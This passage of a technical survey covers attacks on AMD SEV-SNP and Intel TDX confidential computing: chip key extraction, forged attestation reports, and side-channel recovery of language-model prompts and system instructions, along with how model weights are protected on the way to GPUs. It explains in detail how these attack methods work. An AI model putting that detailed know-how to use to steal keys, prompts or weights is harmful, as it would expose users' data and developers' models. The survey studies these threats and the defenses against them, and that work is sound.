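*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) showed how to steal the keys with physical access to a chip. The attack targets the moment when the Secure Processor decides which firmware to trust. The processor's built-in code loads AMD's public key from a flash chip on the motherboard, compares the key's hash with a stored value, and then uses the key to check the rest of the firmware.

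The researchers replaced AMD's public key with their own and briefly lowered the Secure Processor's voltage while it checked the key. A short voltage drop can make a processor skip or corrupt an instruction, which could lead it to accept the wrong key. They soldered two wires to the connection that controls the voltage, sent commands from a $30 microcontroller, and used a $12 device to rewrite the flash chip. If an attempt failed, the equipment reset the processor and tried again, more than 1,100 times an hour.

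The attack worked on EPYC chips from Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3. On SEV-SNP chips, it gave the researchers the seeds they needed to compute VCEKs for every combination of firmware versions. As proof, they signed their paper's title with the stolen keys, and anyone can check the signatures using public keys from AMD's servers.

AMD replied that this was not a remote attack. Buhren answered that the attack didn't require tampering with machines in the data center, according to Windows Central's *AMD and researchers spar over shocking attack's real-world dangers*. The attacker needs physical access to a chip, but can use one they bought themselves.

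AMD still excludes this type of attack from its threat model. According to Vulners' *Voltage Fault Injection on SEV Virtual Machines* (2025), AMD says integrity checks in newer EPYC chips may deter it.

### EntrySign

EntrySign, which Google disclosed in February 2025, let a host install its own microcode. Malicious microcode can remove a guest's protection without stealing the VCEK, while the Secure Processor continues to sign genuine reports. The attacker needs administrator access to the host, according to Google's advisory (reproduced in Openwall, 2025).

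An AMD processor should accept only microcode that AMD has signed. The signature covers a hash of the patch, so it must be practically impossible to find two patches with the same hash. AMD's chips computed this hash with CMAC, a function designed for two parties who share a secret key. CMAC isn't a secure hash if an attacker knows the key.

CMAC processes data in 16-byte blocks. It combines each block mᵢ with the previous result and encrypts them:

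xᵢ = E(xᵢ₋₁ ⊕ mᵢ).

Suppose hashing AMD's patch produces the intermediate value x, and hashing a malicious patch produces y. An attacker who knows the key can reverse the encryption and add the block m = y ⊕ E⁻¹(x) to the malicious patch. The next value is E(y ⊕ m) = x. If the remaining blocks are the same, both patches end with the same hash, and AMD's signature is valid for both.

If a CMAC key leaks from one chip, every chip that uses the same key is vulnerable. AMD's key was already public. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) reports that Google's researchers found AMD had used an example key from a US government standards document. AMD had reused the key from Zen 1 until at least Zen 4, and in April 2025 it added Zen 5 to the list of affected products.

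AMD replaced CMAC with a secure hash function and updated the Secure Processor to install the new check before the main cores can load a malicious patch. A complete fix requires a BIOS update from the server maker, according to Ubuntu. AMD also raised the SEV firmware version to 24 on third-generation EPYC chips and 23 on fourth-generation chips. Customers can require at least these versions, and an unpatched machine shouldn't have the key needed to attest to them.

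### Running unauthorized firmware on Milan

That protection fails if an attacker has the root seed. Shen and Qin extracted it from an EPYC 7413, a third-generation (Milan) chip, without touching the hardware. Their attack, a firmware attack in the terms used earlier, requires full control of the host's software and the ability to rewrite the flash chip that holds the BIOS and the Secure Processor's firmware. They rewrote the flash chip through the server's remote-management controller.

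They first had to run their own code on the Secure Processor, using an attack they call MilanLaunchy. AMD had encrypted some of Milan's firmware and signed the encrypted version. The chip checked this signature but not the decrypted firmware, so an attacker who changed the decryption key would change the resulting program without invalidating AMD's signature.

The chip checks the decryption key using a secret shared by every Milan chip. An attacker who obtains that secret from any one of them can make a false key pass the check.

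A random false key would turn the firmware into junk, but an attacker can try keys until the first four bytes of junk happen to form a useful instruction. This takes about 2³² attempts, or a few minutes. Controlling a second instruction would take about 2⁶⁴ attempts, which is infeasible, but one is enough because it can make the processor jump to other code. The attacker can leave a complete program in memory to jump to, because the built-in code copies firmware there before checking it and doesn't erase it if the check fails.

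AMD had disclosed the decryption flaw in 2021 without technical details. It stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the bootloader's version number. But AMD couldn't repair the code built into existing chips, and Milan doesn't prevent an attacker from reinstalling the old bootloader.

The version-dependent keys were supposed to make downgrading a chip harmless. A downgraded chip produces only the VCEK for the oldest version, and customers can reject reports signed with that key. An attacker using MilanLaunchy alone can't forge a report from an up-to-date machine.

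### Reading the seed by writing to it

BadFuse, the second part of the attack, removes this protection. The chip's built-in code prevents the bootloader and all later firmware from reading the root seed, but Shen and Qin found that the bootloader can still write to the fuses. They describe two ways to exploit this.

One attack uses an undocumented set of fuses that can replace AMD's public key as the chip's basis for trusting firmware. The attacker burns the hash of their own public key into these fuses, then signs a malicious bootloader labeled version 255. The chip accepts the bootloader and provides the values for that version, which the attacker can use to compute the keys for every lower version.

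The other method finds the seed one bit at a time. The attacker sets a fuse to 1, restarts the server and checks whether the VCEK has changed. If it has, the bit was originally 0; otherwise it was already 1.

Suppose the seed had only four bits, 0110. Setting the first fuse gives 1110 and changes the key, so the first bit was 0. Setting the second and third changes nothing, so those bits were already 1. Setting the fourth changes the key again, so that bit was 0. Recovering the real seed takes 256 rounds. AMD had designed error checks that could have detected the altered seed, but they were switched off.

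By the end, every fuse in the seed is 1, so the chip's own signatures should no longer match AMD's certificates. However, the attacker has a copy of the original seed and can use it to sign reports on any computer. They can claim the latest firmware version, or even one that AMD has not released, because AMD's specification allows customers to request certificates for future versions to prepare for updates.

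Shen and Qin reported BadFuse to AMD on April 8, 2026. Three weeks later, AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on MilanLaunchy, and therefore on a flaw AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published in May, calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021 and doesn't mention the seed extraction.

AMD's reply is unconvincing, because the 2021 fix protects SEV-SNP customers only if old firmware can't produce new keys, and BadFuse lets old firmware produce them. Updating an honest operator's server doesn't help, because the attacker can install the old firmware on a different chip.

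### Three ways to deceive a customer

A stolen key is only one way to make a false claim look genuine:

| What the attacker does | What is false | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a genuine chip sign a false measurement | The identity of the guest's software | Require firmware that fixes the known attacks |
| Signs an invented report with a stolen key | Potentially everything in the report | Reject the stolen key's chip or its whole generation |
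| Forwards a genuine report from another machine | The customer's belief about which machine sent it | Check that the report belongs to this connection |

Fabricked and Mior put a false measurement into a genuine report, which requires control of the server that produces it.

An attacker can mislead a customer by forwarding an accurate attestation report from another machine. Suppose the attacker starts the customer's software correctly on one SEV-SNP server, obtains a report, and sends it to a customer who is connected to an unprotected machine. The signature and measurement are correct, so a customer who checks nothing else will send their secrets to the unprotected machine.

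The block of data that a guest chooses for its report can prevent this. The customer sends the guest a random number, which the guest includes in the report along with a hash of the public key for their encrypted connection. The random number shows that the report is new, and the hash shows that the connection ends inside the attested guest, because only that guest should have the matching private key.

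The attacker could still forward the entire connection to a genuine guest on another server. The customer's secrets would then reach the right software, but possibly on a machine with an interposer attached. These checks also don't protect against a stolen VCEK, because the forger can put any random number and public key into the report.

### How one key affects other servers

Suppose a company plans to send its model weights to a guest on a fully patched server. An attacker buys a used Milan chip and extracts its seed. An accomplice at the cloud provider then redirects the company's connection to an ordinary virtual machine, whose memory the provider can read.

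The attacker writes a report with the expected measurement, debugging off and the latest firmware versions. The report also includes the company's random number and a public key the attacker controls. AMD's key server supplies a valid certificate for the Milan chip. Unless the company checks which chip signed the report, it sends the weights to the attacker. The intended server was never attacked and may not be running. TEE.fail used stolen Intel keys to make the same kind of false claim.

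A forged report can also expose a guest that is already running on a secure server. SEV-SNP lets a separate virtual machine, called a migration agent, help move a guest between servers. The agent can access a key that decrypts the guest's memory during the move. Buhren and Krachenfels explain that an attacker could use a stolen VCEK to persuade the guest's owner to accept a malicious agent.

### What customers can do about stolen keys

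Firmware updates can stop a flaw from exposing keys, but they can't change a root seed that an attacker already has. A patched machine gets a new key only if the update also changes a version number. When AMD fixed another way to run code on the Secure Processor, also reported by Shen, it left the bootloader's version number unchanged on Milan. Customers instead check for the fix through a flag in the attestation report. If no other version number changed, an attacker running code on an unpatched chip might be able to sign a report with the flag set.

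AMD publishes a list of revoked certificates, and Asad and colleagues recommend checking it. But such lists identify certificates by serial number, and every VCEK certificate has serial number zero, so an ordinary entry can't revoke one chip's certificate without affecting the others. AMD could revoke the intermediate key, but that would invalidate the certificates of every Milan server.

AMD could also stop issuing certificates for a compromised chip, but existing copies would remain valid for up to seven years. AMD would first have to learn which chip an attacker had used, and someone who extracts a seed in private has no reason to report it.

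Refusing all Milan chips is more reliable. AMD uses different root keys for Milan and later generations, so a stolen Milan seed can't produce a valid report from a newer chip. The customer has to enforce this, because software that accepts every AMD root key would still accept the forgery. Refusing Milan also means giving up the many Milan servers that clouds still use.

Newer chips may have similar flaws. Zen 4 and Zen 5 stop MilanLaunchy by checking the decrypted firmware. However, Shen and Qin demonstrated BadFuse only on Milan, and their experiments don't show whether later chips protect their fuses against writing. An attacker would first need to run code on the Secure Processor, and AMD (2026) acknowledges that one of the flaws behind BreakFAST could allow this on unpatched machines.

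Customers can also accept reports only from a list of known chip IDs. This would stop an attacker who extracted a key from a chip bought elsewhere. It offers less protection against the cloud provider, which could extract the seed from a Milan server on the list or attach an interposer to it.

Some providers don't reveal chip IDs, which identify the physical machine a customer is on. AMD offers them an alternative signing key, the VLEK, whose certificates identify the provider but not the chip. Customers therefore can't check the chip against a list of known machines. Shen and Qin report that the VCEK protects the VLEK when a provider installs it on a chip, so the VLEK may not be safe if an attacker has that chip's root seed.

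Shen and Qin recommend blocking writes to the seed's fuses and turning on the error checks in future hardware. They also suggest including the firmware's public key, or a hash of the firmware itself, in the VCEK calculation. Malicious firmware labeled version 255 would then produce a different key from AMD's. With a hash of the firmware, however, the chip could no longer produce keys for older versions, and AMD couldn't release several builds under one version number.

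## Recovering prompts from confidential inference

A hostile host can read a user's prompts without forging anything. Even when a guest runs the right software on genuine, fully patched hardware, the host can trace which parts of memory the guest uses, and those parts depend on the text a language model is processing. In 2026, two research teams used such traces to recover whole prompts from confidential VMs. Both attacked Intel TDX, but the host of an SEV-SNP guest can collect much of the same information.

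### How text becomes numbers

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The tokenizer normally runs on the CPU even when the model runs on a GPU. *OTRO* (2026), which proposes a tokenizer that hides its vocabulary lookups, points out that the leak therefore remains when the GPU is protected and all traffic to it is encrypted.

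Tokenizers usually find a token's number in a hash table. A hash function converts the token's text into a bucket number, and each bucket contains a short list of entries. The tokenizer reads the list from the start until it finds the right entry. The hash function and most vocabularies are public, so anyone can work out which entries the tokenizer will read for a given word.

Hornetz and colleagues give the example of looking up "Hello" and "_World", where the underscore stands for a space:

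| Text | Bucket | Entries read, in order | Token number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | 2,813 | PAINT, Hello | 9,259 |
| _World | 3,642 | _Gener, thereum, _World | 4,109 |

The host can learn which 64-byte cache lines the tokenizer touched, but it can't read the entries themselves. Sometimes the lines match more than one entry. For example, the lines that the tokenizer touches when it reaches "Hello" also hold part of the entry for "fection". But the tokenizer has just read "PAINT", which is in bucket 2,813, and "fection" is in bucket 1,712, so the word must be "Hello".

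### Locating the table

The host first has to locate each entry. Hornetz and colleagues attacked llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models. For a given vocabulary, llama.cpp always puts an entry at the same position within its page, but the guest's operating system scatters the pages across memory. Once the host finds one known entry on a page, it can locate all the others there, so for the Llama 3.2 table, which occupied 2,175 pages, it needs to find only 2,175 entries.

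To find an entry, the host sends the model three prompts and traces the guest's page accesses during each one:

1. The first prompt repeats the entry's token about 10 times.
2. The second repeats it about 20 times.
3. The third repeats a different token about 10 times.

The guest should use the right page about twice as often during the second prompt as during the first, and not at all during the third. Checking for this pattern typically left three candidate pages, and the order of the accesses showed which was correct.

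The search took about 10 seconds per page, or six hours in total, and was almost perfectly accurate. The host has to repeat it only if the program restarts. Hornetz and colleagues also describe a way to test 50 tokens at once, which would cut the number of prompts from about 4,000 to 120. Either way, the attacker must be able to send prompts to the same running copy of the program that the victim uses, which is easy on a public service but may be impossible on a private one.

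### Reading one prompt

Once the host has the map, it can wait for a user's prompt. TDXRay traces the guest's page faults on the table and, before blocking a page again, checks which cache lines the guest touched.

By default, TDXRay does this check with Intel's hardware transactions, which are groups of memory operations that the processor either completes together or cancels. The host puts a read of the guest's memory inside a transaction. The read doesn't reveal the data, but the processor cancels the transaction if the guest has recently brought that line into the core's fastest cache. In a test on a table-based version of AES, this method was correct in every trial after 100 encryptions per chosen byte, while timing the reads used 2,000 encryptions per byte and was correct 99.4% of the time.

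The tokenizer also looks up many fragments that don't end up as tokens. Given "Please reverse", it tries "Pl", "le", "ea" and so on, then checks which neighboring fragments it can join into longer ones. If a fragment isn't in the vocabulary, the tokenizer reads to the end of the bucket, and the host wrongly records the last entry. But after choosing the final tokens, llama.cpp looks them all up in order, so the recovered text contains the prompt in one or more continuous passages. The researchers used GPT-5 nano, a small language model from OpenAI, to pick out those passages.

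They scored each result with the formula

similarity = 1 − d/max(|P|, |P′|),

where P is the original prompt, P′ is the recovered one, and |P| and |P′| are their lengths in characters. The edit distance d is the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. For instance, the attack on Llama 3.2 often mistook periods in abbreviations for slashes. If it turned "Rosewood Ave." into "Rosewood Ave/", one of 13 characters would be wrong, so the similarity would be 1 − 1/13, or about 92%.

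The main test used 500 one-sentence questions from a public dataset, and the guest processed each question only once. In a second test, the prompts were 500 invented customer profiles with names, addresses, Social Security numbers and credit card details. Here the researchers counted only exact copies in the raw output, without help from GPT-5 nano:

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
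| Average similarity for questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Card number, expiry date and security code all correct | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Social Security number correct | 90.8% | 99.8% |

Users would be unlikely to notice the attack. While TDXRay was tracing, tokenizing a question took an average of 62 milliseconds for Llama 3.2 and 346 milliseconds for Google's Gemma 3.

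In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel and six companies that publicly rely on confidential computing for private inference: Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### How far the result extends

The test conditions favored the attacker. The TDX guest had one virtual processor and ran a dedicated program that accepted prompts over the network. The accuracy figures also apply only if the host has already located the table correctly.

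Other limits matter less. The models tested had only 1 billion parameters and ran on the CPU, but the tokenizer doesn't use the model's weights, so a larger model or a GPU shouldn't make the tokenizer's lookups harder to trace. The attacker needs to know the vocabulary, but companies that adapt a public model usually keep its vocabulary. A company that built its own vocabulary and kept it secret would not be vulnerable to the attack in this form.

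*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) attacked a larger setup, a TDX guest with 16 virtual processors running models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters. It exploited PowerInfer rather than the tokenizer. PowerInfer is a program that speeds up inference by skipping neurons (small computing units in the model) whose output is zero. Relocate-Vote used the positions of such zeros to infer places named in prompts. PowerInfer makes the zeros easier to detect because it doesn't load the weights they would be multiplied by. Those weights take up 6 or 8 kilobytes per neuron, so page faults alone can show which neurons were active.

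Jo and colleagues traced up to 100 neurons in the model's first layer, which slowed inference by 3.7% to 7.2%. They then used their own copy of the model to rebuild the text one token at a time. At each position, they tried the model's most probable next tokens until one activated the same neurons as in the trace. They measured accuracy with BLEU, which scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. The recovered prompts and responses both scored above 0.95 on all five models.

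Unlike TDXRay, this method doesn't require sending prompts to the victim's model, but it does require a copy of the base model's weights. It also works only if the program skips inactive neurons. Two of the five models, Llama 2 and Gemma, rarely produce exact zeros, so the researchers modified PowerInfer to treat the smaller half of each layer's outputs as zeros. Moving the most active half of the neurons to a GPU, where the host couldn't trace them, protected only some models. The score fell to 0.03 for OPT-6.7b but stayed at 1 for three others.

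### What carries over to SEV-SNP

AMD responded to TDXRay in a bulletin on May 12, 2026. It said the paper contains no new vulnerabilities in AMD products and, as with SNPeek, placed all the techniques outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Prompts may still be exposed on AMD's chips, because an ordinary tokenizer makes secret-dependent memory accesses for every word. To follow AMD's usual advice, developers would need a data-oblivious tokenizer like the one Hornetz and colleagues built.

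TDXRay would not run on an AMD server. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) explain on the project's website that its four tracing techniques exploit features specific to Intel. But an SEV-SNP host can trace page accesses more directly, without going through a trusted module to block pages.

Page accesses alone might reveal a large part of a prompt. In the Llama 3.2 table, about 59 entries share each page, so a lookup that stops at the first entry in its bucket would leave dozens of possible words. But a lookup that passes through two pages would usually identify the word, because the 2,175 pages form about 4.7 million ordered pairs and there are only 128,256 entries. A language model could then infer many of the remaining words from context.

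Cache timing would narrow the choices further, though less precisely than on Intel, because Prime+Probe can't test one exact cache line as TDXRay can. If tokenizing a prompt involved 500 page accesses, checking the cache after each one with Zhang and colleagues' method would add about 42 milliseconds on a 3 GHz processor, which a user would hardly notice.

Berthilsson and Gehrmann solved a similar problem on an SEV-SNP server when they identified most of a WebAssembly program's operations from memory accesses and timing. An attack on the tokenizer is therefore likely to work on SEV-SNP, but its accuracy there is unknown. SparSEEty may be even easier to adapt, since it mainly needs page faults and a record of which parts of the disk the guest reads. Ciphertext hiding wouldn't stop either attack.

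Neither TDXRay nor SparSEEty tested a busy server that handles many users' requests together. With TDXRay slowing each lookup, tokenizing a question for Llama 3.2 took 62 milliseconds. A server that received 20 such questions a second would often be tokenizing several at once, and the host would have to separate the overlapping traces. On TDX, if the host unblocks a page for one virtual processor, the others can use it without causing a fault.

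Batching could also blur the neuron patterns that SparSEEty relies on, because the server would have to load a neuron's weights if any user's text activated it. Jo and colleagues assumed that every user has a separate confidential VM. These difficulties might greatly reduce the attack's accuracy on a large public service, but a hostile host could try to avoid them by sending a chosen user's requests to a server with little other traffic.

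### Attacks on ordinary computers

Two steps after tokenization also use tables. The model looks up each token in an embedding table, which has a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. After the model generates a token, the detokenizer uses another table to turn the token's number back into text. Researchers have attacked both steps on ordinary computers, using an unprivileged program running alongside the model.

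*I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the embedding table. A spy program opens the same model file as the victim, so the operating system gives both programs the same copy in memory. The spy can then use Flush+Reload, which removes rows from the cache and checks which ones the victim loads again.

The model generates its response one token at a time, at regular intervals, so the attack could recover the words in order and discard readings that didn't fit the timing. The model processes the prompt's tokens together, so the attack recovered them out of order. A second language model then reordered them, using the recovered response as context. Across five victim models, the average character similarity was 94.8% for responses and 82.7% for prompts. For prompts of about 200 tokens, similarity fell to between 32% and 34%, although the reconstructions still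 had roughly the right meaning.

Adiletta and Sunar (2025) used a similar attack in *Spill The Beans* to steal API keys, the secret codes that programs use to log in to online services. Their spy program could watch only a limited number of rows before the cache replaced the evidence, and about 200 worked best in their tests. That many rows cover little of the English language, but API keys are random strings of digits and letters that use a much smaller set of tokens, so the attacker can choose rows that are likely to appear. The attack recovered 80% to 90% of a key from a single observation, compared with about 40% of ordinary English text.

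Both attacks depend on where the embedding table is. Gao and colleagues' attack succeeded against nine of ten programs that ran models on a GPU, but failed against Hugging Face's Transformers because it looked up the embeddings on the GPU. Adiletta and Sunar's attack relied on memory shared between the CPU and GPU.

SEV-SNP blocks Flush+Reload between the host and a guest, but the host may not need it. If a model's embedding rows have 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each, every row takes up 8,192 bytes, or two pages. The host could then tell from page faults alone which token the guest was processing. Compressed models have smaller rows, so the rows for several tokens might share a page. Neither paper tested this on a confidential VM, but Jo and colleagues take the embedding leak seriously enough to assume that the developer has already removed it.

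### Turning numbers back into text

*Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does not need a shared table. It uses Flush+Reload only on the detokenizer's program code, which operating systems normally share between programs, to detect when a lookup is about to happen. It then uses Prime+Probe to see which parts of the core's fastest cache the lookup touched.

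This cache has only 64 sets, far too few to tell tens of thousands of tokens apart. A single reading identified the token less than 1% of the time. The researchers therefore sorted the readings into 64 groups and trained a language model to translate sequences of groups into sentences. This works because most of the possible combinations of tokens don't make sense, just as people can often read a sentence with missing letters because few letters would fit.

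The attacker has to learn which readings belong to which tokens by sending prompts to the same running program. In one setup, 250 prompts that asked the model to repeat chosen tokens were enough and took about six minutes. About 7,650 ordinary questions worked almost as well.

In controlled tests on two collections of text, the attack's success rates for full responses ranged from 57% to 93%. The scoring was lenient. A language model judged whether the recovered text had the same meaning as the original, and it counted as a success one response in which "Fibromyalgia and Chronic Fatigue Syndrome" had become "Cyanobacteria and fungi". In a live test on OpenClaw, a popular AI agent program, the attack recovered the opening of a response 30% of the time, about half the rate in the matching controlled test.

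The spy program has to run on the other thread of the victim's core, so disabling SMT stops this version. A hostile hypervisor wouldn't need the other thread, since it can interrupt the guest and measure the cache from the same core. It could also use a page fault on the detokenizer's code to time the measurement. Hornetz and colleagues expect responses to leak from confidential VMs too. Each entry in llama.cpp's detokenization table is 40 bytes, and under ideal conditions the cache lines a lookup touches should identify the exact token, though they haven't tested this.

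### Packet sizes, response times and shared caches

Some leaks don't involve the guest's memory, so no improvement to SEV-SNP would fix them. A confidential VM's network traffic passes through the host, which can see the size and timing of every encrypted packet. Chatbots often send each token as soon as the model generates it, and encryption hides each token's letters but not its length. If the response is "You have diabetes", an observer might see tokens of 3, 5 and 9 characters, counting the spaces. Many phrases fit that pattern, but far fewer fit the pattern of a whole paragraph. According to Adiletta and Sunar, researchers have used a language model to recover entire sentences from AI assistants' encrypted traffic in this way.

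Total response time also reveals information because it depends on how many tokens the model generates. The same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so an observer may be able to tell which language a user is translating into. When a model classifies documents and explains its choice, the length of the explanation may reveal the category. Adiletta and Sunar cite a study in which both were inferred with high accuracy. Timing usually reveals less than packet sizes do. Hornetz and colleagues cite a finding by Carlini and Nasr that someone who only watches the network can learn limited information, such as the topic of a conversation.

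Shared prompt caches let one customer spy on another without access to the host. A server can keep its intermediate results for a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, which makes the second response faster. An attacker who suspects that someone's prompt began with "the merger with Acme" can send a prompt that begins with those words and time the response. If a fast response suggests the guess is right, the attacker can try different next words and extend the text step by step. Adiletta and Sunar describe work by Song and colleagues that reconstructed private prompts and system instructions (the developer's hidden directions to the model) from such timing differences.

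The guest's memory stays encrypted throughout, and its attestation report is accurate. The information leaks through response times, because the service answers faster when a prompt contains text it has already cached for another user. Giving each user a separate cache prevents this, but the server then has to process the same text again for every user who sends it.

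## Protecting model weights across the CPU and GPU

A model's weights stay in a confidential VM for as long as the service runs, whereas a prompt is there for seconds. The weights also move from a storage server through the guest's memory to a GPU, and their protection changes at each step.

### From storage to the GPU

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes a typical design. The model developer encrypts the weight file with a random data key before uploading it. A key management service encrypts the data key with a second key, which the service holds. The developer can then keep the encrypted file and the encrypted data key in ordinary cloud storage, because neither can be decrypted without the service.

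The guest's software contains no secrets. It is a general program for loading models, and it gets the data key as follows:

1. The guest creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation report.
2. It sends the report and the encrypted data key to the key management service.
3. The service checks the report, decrypts the data key, encrypts it with the guest's public key and sends it back.
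4. The guest recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

The guest then encrypts the weights again with a key it shares with the GPU and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them and keeps them in its own memory.

| Step | What the developer has to trust | An attack that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The key management service | Taking over an account that controls the service |
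| Key release | The AMD Secure Processor, which signs the report | Forging a report with a stolen VCEK, or faking a measurement with Fabricked or Mior |
| Decryption | The EPYC processor and the guest's software | Stealing the data key with Skyfall, or reading guest memory with RMPocalypse |
| Transfer | The guest's GPU driver and the GPU's encryption hardware | Stealing the transfer keys from the guest |
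| Use | The GPU's hardware and firmware | Taking over the guest, which controls the GPU |

The cloud provider's own key management service is the most convenient choice, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the service's access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking a processor. The developer can avoid this by running a separate key management service on its own machine or inside a confidential VM, though Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that building such a service securely is difficult.

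A report by the research organization RAND defines five security levels for model weights. The top two are for models so dangerous that governments might try to steal them. At those levels, confidential computing hardware must protect against physical attacks. SEV-SNP alone does not meet this requirement, because AMD excludes most physical attacks from its threat model.

### Why the key is the easier target

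Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters of 2 bytes each, so its weight file is 400 gigabytes. A 256-bit data key is only 32 bytes. At the speeds that researchers reported for three attacks on SEV-SNP, copying each would take roughly:

| Attack | 32-byte key | 400 gigabytes of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Heracles, at 1.3 seconds per byte | 42 seconds | 16,500 years |
| WeSee, at 72 bytes per second | Half a second | 176 years |
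| RMPocalypse, at 0.9 milliseconds per page | Less than a millisecond | One day |

The attacker first has to find the key in memory, and Heracles works only if the guest copies the key in a way that lets the host guess one byte at a time. But the host already stores the encrypted model file, so even a slow leak of the key can let it decrypt the whole model.

A guest can reduce the danger by erasing the data key as soon as it has decrypted the weights, but the host can make the guest request the key again by restarting it. Repeated requests would at least show up in the key management service's logs, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend monitoring. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline except when a guest needs to load the weights. Changing the key after a theft protects new copies of the file but not those the attacker already has.

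The keys that encrypt transfers to the GPU are another small target. The host can record everything the guest sends to the GPU, so an attacker who later steals the right key from guest memory should be able to decrypt the recording.

### How a confidential GPU receives data

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) explains that the H100's confidential mode also requires a CPU with a feature such as SEV-SNP or TDX. A weakness in the guest VM therefore undermines the GPU's protection, even if the GPU itself has no flaws.

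Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how this mode operates by experimenting with an H100 in an SEV-SNP server. The GPU can't read the guest's private memory, so the guest and GPU exchange encrypted data through a buffer in shared memory. They first use the standard SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) protocol to agree on a master secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different types of traffic.

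To send weights, the guest encrypts them in private memory and copies the ciphertext into the shared buffer. A circuit on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of GPU memory. The encryption uses a counter that increases with every transfer. If the host resends old ciphertext, the counter no longer matches and the GPU rejects it. The counter also makes the same data encrypt to different ciphertext each time, unlike in SEV-SNP's encrypted memory.

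A host can normally read a GPU's memory and control registers over the PCIe connection between the GPU and the CPU. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks access to the protected memory and most of the registers. Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million register positions from the host. In ordinary mode, 7.94% returned a nonzero value, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode. That still left 1,042 readable positions, and NVIDIA hasn't published what most of its registers do.

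### GPU memory and attestation

The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 also doesn't encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, but NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption for both.

For a single H100, the lack of memory encryption is less serious than it would be for a server's main memory. The H100's memory is inside the same package as the GPU, so an interposer can't fit between them. An attacker would have to open the package and probe tiny connections, which Gu and colleagues say would probably destroy the chip. NVLink is more exposed because it runs between separate chips. A large model that spans several H100s therefore needs either physical security or slower encrypted transfers through the host.

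GPU attestation resembles SEV-SNP's. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU, and that key signs a certificate for a separate attestation key. The attestation key signs a report containing 64 measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings. A program in the guest checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the certificates, then compares the measurements with NVIDIA's published values. The guest should start using the GPU only after both checks pass.

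As TEE.fail showed, a valid GPU report doesn't establish that the guest controlling the GPU is genuine.

### Weak points in the transfer

Gu and colleagues identified six routes that data take between the guest and the GPU. On the main control route, NVIDIA had encrypted the contents of commands but not the headers that list their order and position. A host can read these headers to follow what the driver is doing, and may also be able to change them so that the GPU skips, repeats or reorders commands.

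On another route, the duration of a transfer revealed some information about its size. The signals indicating that the GPU has finished erasing memory were also unprotected, so a host could interfere with them. The researchers couldn't inspect the route that carries model weights and computations because its software, part of NVIDIA's CUDA platform, is closed source.

The researchers didn't steal any weights or prompts, so they demonstrated weaknesses rather than a complete attack. They reported the weaknesses to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the remaining headers and signals.

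### Trusted I/O

Shared buffers force the guest to encrypt everything in software, and programmers have to remember to protect every type of message. A newer approach lets a GPU access the guest's private memory directly. AMD calls this Trusted I/O, or SEV-TIO, and it combines three standards:

- SPDM lets the guest check the GPU's identity and firmware.
- IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) has hardware at both ends encrypt the PCIe link.
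- TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) controls how the host assigns the GPU to a guest and takes it back.

The guest has to accept the GPU before the GPU can reach the guest's private memory. After that, the IOMMU allows or blocks each of the GPU's requests.

Trusted I/O was not ready for ordinary use in early 2026. Linux 6.19, released in February, had only initial support for link encryption and device authentication. Gu and colleagues cite NVIDIA release notes showing that both Hopper and Blackwell still relied on shared buffers.

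Trusted I/O should remove some of the weaknesses in the current transfer system, but it makes the guest more dependent on the IOMMU. BreakFAST turned off the IOMMU's ownership checks on unpatched servers, so Trusted I/O will be safe only if AMD prevents a hostile host from changing the IOMMU's settings.

### The cost of protecting the GPU

Older estimates of how much confidential computing reduces performance vary widely because they often compare different setups. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran each test on the same server with protection on and off. They used eight B200 GPUs and an Intel processor with TDX, so the results are only a guide to performance under SEV-SNP. Both work for a confidential computing company, and they didn't test the system's security.

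| Workload | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| One GPU, tuned software | Less than 1% |
| A 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, tuned | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, tuned | About 3% |
| One GPU, standard software and settings | 35% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

Protection slowed communication, adding about 12 microseconds to every command the CPU sent to the GPU, but it did not slow computation on the GPU. In a test program that imitated a language model, each step needed about 181 commands and took 2.41 times as long with protection as without it. Packaging all the commands into one reduced this ratio to 1.04.

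Encrypting the traffic between GPUs adds overhead that better software can't fully remove. Training loses more performance because it involves a lot of this traffic.

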